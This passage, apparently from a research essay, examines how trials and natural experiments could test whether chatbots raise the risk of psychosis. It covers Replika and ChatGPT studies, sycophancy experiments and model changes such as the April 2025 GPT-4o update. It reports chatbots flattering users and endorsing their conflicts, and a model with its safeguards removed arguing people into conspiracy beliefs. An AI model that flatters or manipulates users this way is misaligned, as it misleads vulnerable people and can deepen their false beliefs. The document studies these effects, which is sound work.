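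For comparison, one of the larger existing trials followed 981 people for four weeks. The number of new psychotic disorders we would expect among them is:

981 × (25 / 100,000) × (4 / 52) ≈ 0.02

Even if the chatbot had multiplied the risk by 100, there would have been only about two cases. A trial this small can't show that chatbots don't raise the risk of psychosis, and it wasn't designed to.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

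In that trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice) with three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice). At the end, they used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

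Participants also chose how long to talk each day, and their daily averages ranged from one to 28 minutes. The table lists daily use separately from the random assignments. Its figures are regression coefficients, and negative values mean less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Comparison | What decided it | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Chance | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
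| Engaging voice instead of text | Chance | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Chance | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups, and the differences are small for scales of four or five points. The last row describes how the outcomes rose with time spent, so its size isn't comparable with the others. It is also the result most likely to mislead, because it comes from a randomised trial that did not randomise time spent. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that would not account for later events. To learn whether longer use makes people lonelier, they would have had to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to,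 say, an hour.

The first three rows are also harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent talking. People talked for an average of 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so someone who talked for six minutes was fairly typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Comparing people who talked for equally long partly means comparing keen users with ordinary ones, which loses some of the benefit of randomisation. The adjustment also leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid both problems.

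Across all arms, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A companion chatbot against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, in the comparison group, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

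The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale at day 7), but not after three. With so many measures and dates, one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

This is weak evidence that companion chatbots have no effect, because the trial was small. With about 78 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is fairly large for three weeks of brief chats. It had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

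Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported a greater effect on their social lives, usually a good one (a correlation of 0.52). The same pattern was weaker among the people playing word games (0.33). People presumably don't form relationships with word games, so part of the pattern probably reflects how some people answer questionnaires. The Replika correlation alone therefore doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as human makes it more influential.

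### Trials of sycophantic replies

Sycophancy is easier to randomise than time spent using a chatbot, because researchers can instruct the same model to be more or less agreeable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

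On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right". They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 0.61 points more willing to use the chatbot again. In the other two experiments, participants read a reply about an imagined conflict, and the effect on feeling in the right was larger (2.07 and 1.55 points). Telling participants that a human had written the reply made no clear difference to how much it swayed them.

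These are large effects for one short conversation, but the study compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. The disapproving chatbot could have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, along with a sycophantic one, a challenging one and a group with no chatbot. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic group felt more certain of their views than the challenged group did, but no more certain than the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants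 who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked to a neutral one. Together with the experiments in *Science*, these results suggest that disapproval from the chatbot produced part of the effect reported there, although the two papers used different questions and different instructions to the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find that people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social life than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), an effect the shorter experiments could not have detected. They didn't spend less time with others. Their chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for part of their lower satisfaction. The same effect might make someone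 with growing suspicions less inclined to mention them to a friend who would disagree, but nobody has tested that.

### The closest trials to a test of delusions

Several published trials have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and then measured false or unusual beliefs, but none appears to have measured paranoia or delusional conviction.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer. A delusion also involves confidence that exceeds the evidence, but a wrong guess about a puzzle has no personal meaning, and people lose little by giving it up.

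Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that matter more to people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed a model to argue for or against it. After one conversation with GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who heard the case for it. With the ordinary GPT-4o the rise was 11.9 points, so the safeguards made little difference. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise fell to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

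The experiments show that a chatbot can change what people believe about the world within minutes, but they are less informative about psychosis. The participants had chosen theories they already found half plausible, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly follows the user. Many people hold the same conspiracy theories, and most of them are not ill. The new beliefs were also easy to correct, while a delusion by definition resists such correction. After a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start.

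Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured something closer to a common theme of the reported cases, the belief that the chatbot is conscious. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of eagerness and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People given the more eager versions scored 4.9 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on questions about whether AI really is conscious and has feelings. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

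In the same trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, to test an effect that audits had left open. Memory had no clear effect on participants' mental or social health, but it raised their ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points. That is a modest effect after a month of short chats, and it doesn't show what memory does when a chatbot has stored a user's delusions.

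### Why a null result over weeks settles little

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of the eager versions on emotional health, a combined measure based on questions about depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Unlike the Replika result, this is good evidence that the average effect over four weeks was close to zero.

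The trials are much weaker evidence about longer or heavier use. People in the trial by Fang and colleagues talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours in total over a month, and those who did the minimum in the Replika trial talked for three and a half hours. Someone preoccupied with an idea can exceed either total in one night. In the reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues collected, the 64 people whose length of chatbot use was known had typically been using one for 12 months. That figure is how long they had used a chatbot, not how long it took to harm them, and Ms. A became ill within days.

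Some effects may appear only with repetition. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot. A month later, those given the more eager versions were no more likely than the rest to believe that AI is conscious. The contrast with the four-week trial suggests that this belief develops only with repeated conversations. But the single-session group had gone a month without the chatbot, so a brief effect could also have faded. Not all effects build up with repetition. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers experiments in which people had a single political conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind after three weeks of personal conversations.

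A chatbot trial in which the average participant stays well could still miss harm that is slow or rare. An experiment on video recommendations had the same limitation. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and randomly gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on their opinions about policy, which is evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations can quickly convert an ordinary viewer. But the finding covers only short-term exposure, and the team acknowledged that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. The experiment would not have detected a change that took two years, or a drastic change in one viewer in 10,000.

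### Symptoms in place of illness

A trial can be smaller if it measures symptoms, which everyone has to some degree, instead of counting people who fall ill. Trials of treatments for psychosis already do this. The main outcome of one trial on the ISRCTN register is how strongly patients believe their persecutory delusion, from 0 to 100%. It also measures paranoia and the severity of delusions on standard scales, and patients wear a movement sensor for a week. *Effectiveness and efficiency of Virtual Reality cognitive behavioural therapy for paranoid delusions* (Veling, 2025) randomised only 98 patients between two kinds of therapy and measured how paranoid they felt at particular moments in daily life.

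A chatbot trial could borrow these measures. Suppose that conviction scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want to detect a difference of 10 points. Then:

people per arm = 2 × 7.85 × (25 / 10)² ≈ 98

Fewer than 200 patients would be enough, compared with 1,800 for a trial that counted new illnesses at a high-risk clinic.

A change in symptoms may not lead to a change in illness. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting them to save lives, until a trial showed that some of the drugs increased deaths. A chatbot might make thousands of people slightly more suspicious for an evening without making any of them psychotic. To find out whether a symptom scale is a good stand-in for later illness, researchers would need at least some trials that measured both.

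A serious effect on a few people can also be hard to detect in an average. If a chatbot raised the conviction of one user in 1,000 by 60 points and affected nobody else, the average would rise by 0.06 points, and detecting that would take about 2.7 million people per arm. Researchers should also report how many people in each arm had a large, lasting rise, and check those people individually. With a few hundred participants, they would probably still miss an effect that rare.

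The ethical limits depend on whether researchers expect symptoms to improve or worsen. It may be acceptable to make healthy volunteers briefly more confident about a puzzle or a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to keep risks low, and Costello and colleagues corrected every false claim afterwards. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues could press a button to end a conversation and alert the team, but did so only for technical faults. None of these safeguards would be adequate for a trial that tried to strengthen a patient's paranoia, because correction works poorly on delusions and a person who is losing touch with reality may see no reason to press a button.

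An ethics committee would probably require such a trial to exclude anyone with a history of psychosis. This would protect the people at greatest risk, but the trial could not then measure how chatbots affect them. In the imaginary town where only 1,000 residents could become psychotic, a trial that excluded all 1,000 would find no harm, even if chatbots could cause psychosis in some of them.

### Reducing the exposure

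Researchers can avoid much of this problem by removing a possible harm instead of adding one. They could recruit heavy chatbot users from clinics for people at high risk of psychosis, and randomly offer half of them help to use the chatbot less. If the help reduces their use, fewer of that half should become psychotic if the chatbot contributes to the illness, but the rates should be similar in both halves if early illness merely causes the heavy use.

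A trial in which some heavy users cut down needs just as many people, but no one has to use a chatbot more than they already do. If 20% of heavy users would fall ill in a year and cutting down would reduce this to 15%, the trial again needs about 900 people per arm.

Patients in such a trial who cut down on chatbot use may also sleep more, ring a friend or spend the extra hours on web forums, so an improvement would not show that the chatbot's replies had been the problem. That may not matter to a doctor who only wants to know whether to advise patients to cut down. Patients would also know which group they were in, and someone who had worked hard to stop might report feeling better for that reason. Clinicians who don't know the assignments should therefore judge who has become psychotic.

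Replacing the model would better isolate the effect of the chatbot's replies. Half the patients could receive a chatbot that challenges delusional statements, while the other half kept the one they had. The two could look the same on screen, though regular users might notice the change in tone. Patients could also switch to another app. If half of those given the safer model kept using their old chatbot as before, the risk in that arm would fall only to 17.5%, and the trial would need about 3,800 people per arm instead of 900.

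Chatbots also have less room for improvement than they did. In the audits, recent models such as GPT-5.2 challenged delusions far more often than GPT-4o did, so patients who already use these models might gain little from a safer version. Researchers would learn most from people who use the more sycophantic chatbots, and would need to record which model each person used at the start.

Even a trial that only reduces exposure can do harm, because some patients rely on a chatbot for company and losing it may distress them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending was six points higher (on a 100-point scale) among people given the relationship-seeking versions. Those people were healthy volunteers who had used the chatbot for a few weeks, so a lonely patient who has talked to the same companion for a year might be much more distressed by losing it. Researchers would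 have to offer a substitute and let patients return to the chatbot.

Researchers would also be watching high-risk people in the comparison group continue to do something that might make them ill. This is defensible only while experts disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis and everyone in the trial receives normal care. If a clinician notices that a patient's chatbot is encouraging a dangerous plan, they must step in, even though each intervention makes the two arms more alike.

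### Withholding a new model from some users

Only AI companies have enough users to run a trial in the general public. When a company releases a new model, it can keep a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, on the old one for a time. Software companies commonly use holdouts to measure whether a new feature keeps people using a product. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Detecting a doubling of risk would take 94,000 people per arm, or about one in 8,500 of those users, and detecting a 10% increase in risk would take 6.6 million, which is still less than 1%.

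A holdout avoids most of the problems of small trials. Participants use the chatbot as they normally would, for as long as they like, and they include the heaviest users. Because the new model is assigned at random, a difference in illness between the groups would be hard to attribute to anything other than the model. Some users would also use other chatbots, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is.

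But the company doesn't know which users have become psychotic. It could count worrying messages instead, but a new model may change what people write without changing how ill they are. A sound holdout study would need diagnoses from health records as well as the company's record of which model each user had.

Consent is the other obstacle. Companies routinely test changes on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. That is hard to defend when the outcome is a psychotic illness, and linking someone's account to their medical records without asking would be worse. But if the company asked for consent, the most suspicious people would often refuse. Asking before random assignment would prevent refusals from making the groups different, but the result would apply only to people willing to take part.

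Whether the holdout is ethical depends on what the company already believes. If it has good evidence that the new model is safer, it shouldn't leave 94,000 people on the old one for a year to prove it. If it doesn't know which model is safer, a holdout exposes nobody to more risk than an ordinary release would, and may reveal a harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. An independent committee should check the cases as they accumulate and be able to end the trial early.

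### When the company changes the product during the trial

The experiments that university researchers and Meta ran on Facebook around the 2020 US election illustrate another danger. Meta, which owns Facebook, kept control of the raw data. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly switched some consenting users to a chronological feed, while others kept Facebook's usual algorithm. After three months, the two groups were about equally polarised.

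Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the study's "usual" algorithm included emergency measures Meta had introduced around the election. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24% during the study. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings in a published reply.

The randomised comparison is still valid despite the objection, because both groups took part during the same weeks. It measures the effect of leaving the algorithm that Facebook was running at the time. It can't show that the algorithm Facebook ran before the emergency measures was harmless, though many readers would interpret the result that way.

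Chatbot trials are even more vulnerable to this problem because companies replace their models so often. Suppose a high-risk clinic compares a company's standard chatbot with a safer one for a year. The standard chatbot raises the yearly risk of falling ill from 15% to 20%, but the company fixes it after three months of bad publicity. About 16.3% of people in that arm would fall ill over the year, and a trial would need about 13,000 people per arm to detect the difference from 15%. With 900 per arm, researchers would probably find no significant difference, and the company could cite the trial as evidence that its original chatbot had been safe.

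*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version throughout a study. That works well for a three-week trial, but in a year-long trial the company might have to keep supplying patients with a version it had withdrawn from everyone else as dangerous, which no ethics committee should allow. If the version changed mid-trial, researchers would have to record which version each person used each day and compare the arms separately before and after the change, with fewer cases in each comparison.

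## Using model changes and withdrawals as natural experiments

Frequent model changes complicate trials, but they also alter millions of people's chatbots on known dates, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments. A natural experiment is a change made for reasons other than research that exposes some people and not others, or exposes everyone from a known date. For example, a man who used ChatGPT on 23 April 2025 didn't choose to receive a more sycophantic model two days later. His loneliness or early symptoms might explain why he was using a chatbot, but not why the chatbot changed that week.

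### When the chatbots changed

| Date | Change | Who it affected | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | ChatGPT users worldwide | No obvious group |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT starts to draw on all past conversations | Paying users outside most of Europe; free users get a lighter version from 3 June | Europeans; free users |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-4o more sycophantic, and starts to undo this on 28 April | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None after the launch |
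| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Everyone, but paying users regain GPT-4o about a day later | Paying and free users |
| October 2025 | Character.AI bans under-18s | Users under 18 | Users slightly over 18 |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | The few people still using it | People who had already moved to newer models |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rise in illness after the release could therefore be due to any of several versions.

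The memory upgrade is more promising because it reached people at different times. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) gives the dates for paying and free users. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* reported that the upgrade at first excluded the UK and the European Economic Area. By June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025), Europeans could have it too, but they saw a prompt first, while elsewhere it turned on automatically for anyone who already used memory. Researchers should compare all Europeans with all users elsewhere, because comparing only the Europeans who accepted the prompt would bring back the selection effect that a natural experiment is supposed to avoid.

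The upgrade also came only two weeks before the sycophantic update. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the United States, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the two changes.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got the model back. Free users lost it for good. If the illness rate then fell among free users but not among paying ones, GPT-4o might have been a cause. But the newer models differed from it in several ways, and a change in the illness rate would not show which difference was responsible. In tests by Keeman and Keeman,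 GPT-5-mini scored about the same as GPT-4o for empathy (8.83 against 8.73 out of 10), but it was better at detecting crises and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people, and we would expect 200 of them to develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway. Even if the model had doubled their risk and removing it had ended the excess at once, there would have been only about 200 fewer cases worldwide over the next year.

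Researchers can also study what happens before and after age limits and national bans take effect. Character.AI's ban for under-18s followed lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, as Keeman and Keeman note. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban, since the two groups are similar and see the same news. The comparison would fail if many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, so researchers could compare Italy with neighbouring countries. But far fewer people then had long, personal conversations with chatbots, and Italians could use VPNs to get round the block.

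### Projecting the old trend

When a change reaches everyone at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure the trend before the change, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. A simple version is:

cases in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *months since the change*

*a* is the starting level, and *b* is the monthly trend before the change. *After* is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and the last term is also 0 before the change. *c* measures a sudden jump in cases, and *d* measures a gradual build-up.

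Suppose a country's monthly count of first psychotic episodes rises steadily from 1,000 to 1,120 over the year before a new model comes out. If that trend continued, the count would be 1,180 six months after the release. If doctors record 1,280 that month, there are 100 more cases than expected.

We can blame the model for those 100 cases only if we assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed around the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million that autumn. This growth alone could raise the number of cases, and the projection allows for a steady rise but not a sudden acceleration. OpenAI also released GPT-5 in August, shortly before students in many countries returned to school or university, so researchers would need several earlier years of data to account for seasonal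 changes.

Doctors must also record cases in the same way throughout, and researchers must choose which release date to test before they look at the data. If they test 12 release dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Researchers can relax some of these assumptions if the change reaches some people later than others. The method is called difference-in-differences:

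effect = (after − before, where the chatbot changed) − (after − before, where it did not)

If yearly incidence rises from 30 to 36 per 100,000 in a region that gets a new memory feature, and from 26 to 29 in a region that doesn't, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 cases per 100,000. The regions can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first region would also have gained 3 cases per 100,000 without the feature. If researchers instead assume that both would have grown by the same percentage, the estimate falls to about 2.5. They should choose between these assumptions before they see the results.

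*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the best model for a chatbot study. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before it admitted the general public in September 2006. The three economists dated its arrival at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges with access. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health, collected between 2000 and 2008.

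After Facebook arrived at a college, its students' score on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by two percentage points, from 25%.

Facebook launched first at more selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. This difference alone does not bias the result, because the method compares changes in mental health rather than levels. Different trends would bias it, so the team checked the semesters before Facebook arrived and found no sign that the colleges were already diverging. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time because they started college in different years. In the short to medium term, the harm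 grew with longer exposure.

Harm that grows over time can also bias the estimate. Students' mental health may still be declining because of Facebook a year after their college gained access. If researchers use that college as the comparison for one that has just gained access, the decline at the second college will look too small. Braghieri and colleagues repeated their analysis with newer methods that avoid such comparisons. A chatbot study would need to do the same, since any harm could build up over months.

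Across all students, the estimated rises in depression diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The rises were clear only among students whose characteristics, such as age and sex, predicted the greatest susceptibility to mental illness. An effect on psychosis would probably be even harder to detect, because about 1,000 times as many of these students had depression as would normally develop a psychotic disorder in a year.

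The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate describes the effect on a whole college. This approach worked well because about 85% of students joined. A chatbot feature for paying users would be much harder to study this way. If 5% of a country's adults had the feature and it doubled their risk, national incidence would rise by only 5%.

Because Facebook opened at colleges in stages, the economists could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet, and so separate its effect from that of a bad job market or a frightening news story in the same month. A worldwide update to ChatGPT reaches all its users at once, so it leaves no similar comparison group. Researchers could compare ChatGPT users with people who use another chatbot or none, but those people chose not to use ChatGPT, and their illness rates may already have been changing differently before the update.

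### Four days in April 2025

The sycophantic update looks at first like an ideal natural experiment. OpenAI did not announce it prominently, so users' expectations can't explain much of what happened in the first days, and the company soon reversed it. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the reversal, the company put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. At the usual rate of 25 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, the number we would expect in four days is:

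expected cases = 500,000,000 × (25 / 100,000) × (4 / 365) ≈ 1,370

Suppose the update doubled the risk of the heaviest 5% of users while it lasted, and that these users otherwise had the same risk as everyone else. It would have caused about 70 extra cases (5% of 1,370), bringing the total to about 1,440. But the count would also vary by chance, typically by about 37 (the square root of 1,370), so anything from about 1,300 to 1,440 would be unremarkable.

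That result assumes someone could count every case in the world. In a country with a tenth of the users, we would expect 137 cases, and the update would add 7, against chance variation of about 12. Researchers would have a good chance of detecting the update's effect there only if the heaviest users' risk rose about sixfold. If heavy users were already prone to psychosis and normally fell ill three times as often as other people, a doubling of their risk would add about 19 cases, which would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

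Delay makes the extra cases even harder to detect. A person whose delusions began to form that weekend might not see a doctor until June. If the extra cases reached doctors gradually over 12 weeks, researchers would have to look for the same few cases in a much larger total.

| Where and for how long | Expected cases | Extra cases | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 4 days | 1,370 | 70 | 37 |
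| Worldwide, 12 weeks | 28,800 | 70 | 170 |
| A country with a tenth of users, 4 days | 137 | 7 | 12 |
| A country with a tenth of users, 12 weeks | 2,880 | 7 | 54 |

News coverage could then create an apparent effect larger than the real one. Suppose clinicians worldwide noted chatbot use in 1% of first episodes before the newspaper stories of May 2025 and in 2% afterwards. Recorded cases involving chatbots would rise from 288 to 576 per 12 weeks, an increase about four times as large as the 70 extra illnesses. Counting every first episode, whether or not chatbot use was noted, avoids most of this distortion, though coverage may still prompt some families to seek help sooner.

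The exposure was also shorter and less uniform than "four days" suggests. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The period when all users had the unaltered update therefore lasted less than three days. The earlier version was also a form of GPT-4o, whose sycophancy the company's staff had been discussing for some time. An unchanged incidence in late April would therefore be weak evidence that months with GPT-4o were safe.

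The one randomised comparison was an A/B test before the launch, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and they seemed to like the update. Even with their medical records, the test would probably have been too small to reveal an increase in psychosis. Among 500,000 people using the new version for two weeks, we would expect about five new cases even if the update had no effect.

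The four days are better suited to studying outcomes that are common and change quickly, such as lost sleep or calls to crisis lines. A rise in either would identify a way a sycophantic model might make someone psychotic, but would not establish that the update had done so.

### What people posted

Researchers have so far used these dates mainly to study online posts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorted the posts into themes, and a language model then labelled them. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards when GPT-4o was released.

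This is suggestive, but the method partly determined the date. Dai and colleagues fitted lines that could bend only on the dates of 12 OpenAI releases, so even if the trend had changed in mid-June 2024, they would have placed the change on one of those dates. They call the method a simplified interrupted time series and make no causal claim, noting that related features arrived around the same time, including ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. News stories about chatbots and psychosis can't have started the rise, because they came a year later.

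A theme's share of posts can also grow because people lose interest in other themes. If 3 posts in 100 concern therapy and half of the other 97 disappear, therapy's share almost doubles even though nobody has written more about it. Posts about programming and basic use became less common as people grew familiar with ChatGPT. However, Dai and colleagues found that the total number of posts did not follow the trends they report, which makes this explanation less likely.

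When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, posts on the forum rose from the usual 125 a day to about 700. In the week from 7 August, 1,332 posts complained about the new model or about things users had lost, and at least 406 of these, or 30%, involved emotional support or attachment. By comparison, companionship and social or emotional matters made up 1.9% of all ChatGPT messages in an OpenAI study cited by Dai and colleagues. The posts show that some users felt strongly, but because people are more likely to post when they are upset, they can't be used to estimate how many users felt that way.

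Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts, most of them from X, from the first 48 hours after OpenAI switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Of the Japanese posts, 78% expressed emotional attachment to the old model, compared with 38% of the English ones. Naito stopped after two days because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without public documentation, and a longer study would have mixed reactions to different versions. He calls the switch a natural experiment, but he had no earlier posts and no comparison group. He also searched for terms such as "4o", which people with no opinion about the old model would rarely use. His findings still matter for any study of a withdrawal, because if psychiatric emergencies had risen in August 2025, grief over GPT-4o could have been the cause even if GPT-5 was safer.

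*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind Aalto University's account of Replika users, has the most elaborate design. The researchers compared 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika" on Reddit with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI. They matched people by their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, then compared each group's posts in the year before and the year after a starting date. For Replika users, that date was their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

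Software trained on support forums classified each post by whether it showed signs of loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The share of Replika users' posts with signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups, and the share with signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The published averages suggest that signs of loneliness barely changed among Replika users but fell considerably in the comparison groups. The estimated harm therefore depends on assuming that Replika users would also have become less lonely without the app. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but that test can't rule out a divergence that begins when someone installs Replika.

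Such a divergence is likely because some people turn to Replika just after a breakup or a loss, whereas users don't choose the date of a natural experiment. The later posts also appear to include those in the Replika forums, where people mention loneliness even when they are reporting that it has eased. The study covers 2023, when Replika restricted romantic role-play and upset many users, so some of the distress may have come from that change rather than from using the chatbot.

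Forum posts can show what a particular group of people finds worth saying in public, and when. Their exact dates make them more reliable than memories collected a year later, and researchers can monitor them as they appear. A monitoring method that Dai and colleagues tested on old posts would have flagged the growth in talk of therapy by 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. But researchers can't estimate the incidence of psychosis from a forum, because its members are not typical users, few posts come with a diagnosis, and a person who becomes seriously ill may stop posting or post far more.

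### A better test

A company could turn an ordinary launch into a strong natural experiment by releasing a new model or feature in some regions months before others. Companies already stagger their launches, but the gaps are usually too short. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system that went first to paying users in the United States in 2026, with other countries and free users due to receive it over the following weeks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users started to receive GPT-6 on 7 October 2026 and free users the next day, and the two groups got different versions.

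Suppose that a company releases a new model to half of 100 million users and makes the other half wait a year. Researchers count first psychotic episodes in both halves during the year before the release and the year after it. Each count would normally be about 12,500. If the model doubles the risk of the heaviest 5%, it adds 625 cases to one of the four counts, and:

extra cases / chance variation = 625 / √(4 × 12,500) ≈ 2.8

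That gives about an 80% chance of detecting the harm, but only with health records for 100 million people. The study could be far smaller if researchers linked each person's account to their own health records, because they could then look only at heavy users. They would need about 160,000 heavy users in each half, which is the heaviest 5% of 3.2 million people. Each group would normally have 40 new cases a year, and the harm would raise that to 80 in the exposed group. Researchers would have to identify the heavy users before each year began, because a new model may lead people to use the chatbot more.

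The number of regions matters as well as the number of people. With two regions, a new clinic or a change in diagnostic practice in one of them could look like an effect of the model. Randomizing the order across 40 regions should roughly balance such local events. A delay of a year raises the same ethical questions as a holdout. Researchers would also need a reliable record of who had which version on which day.

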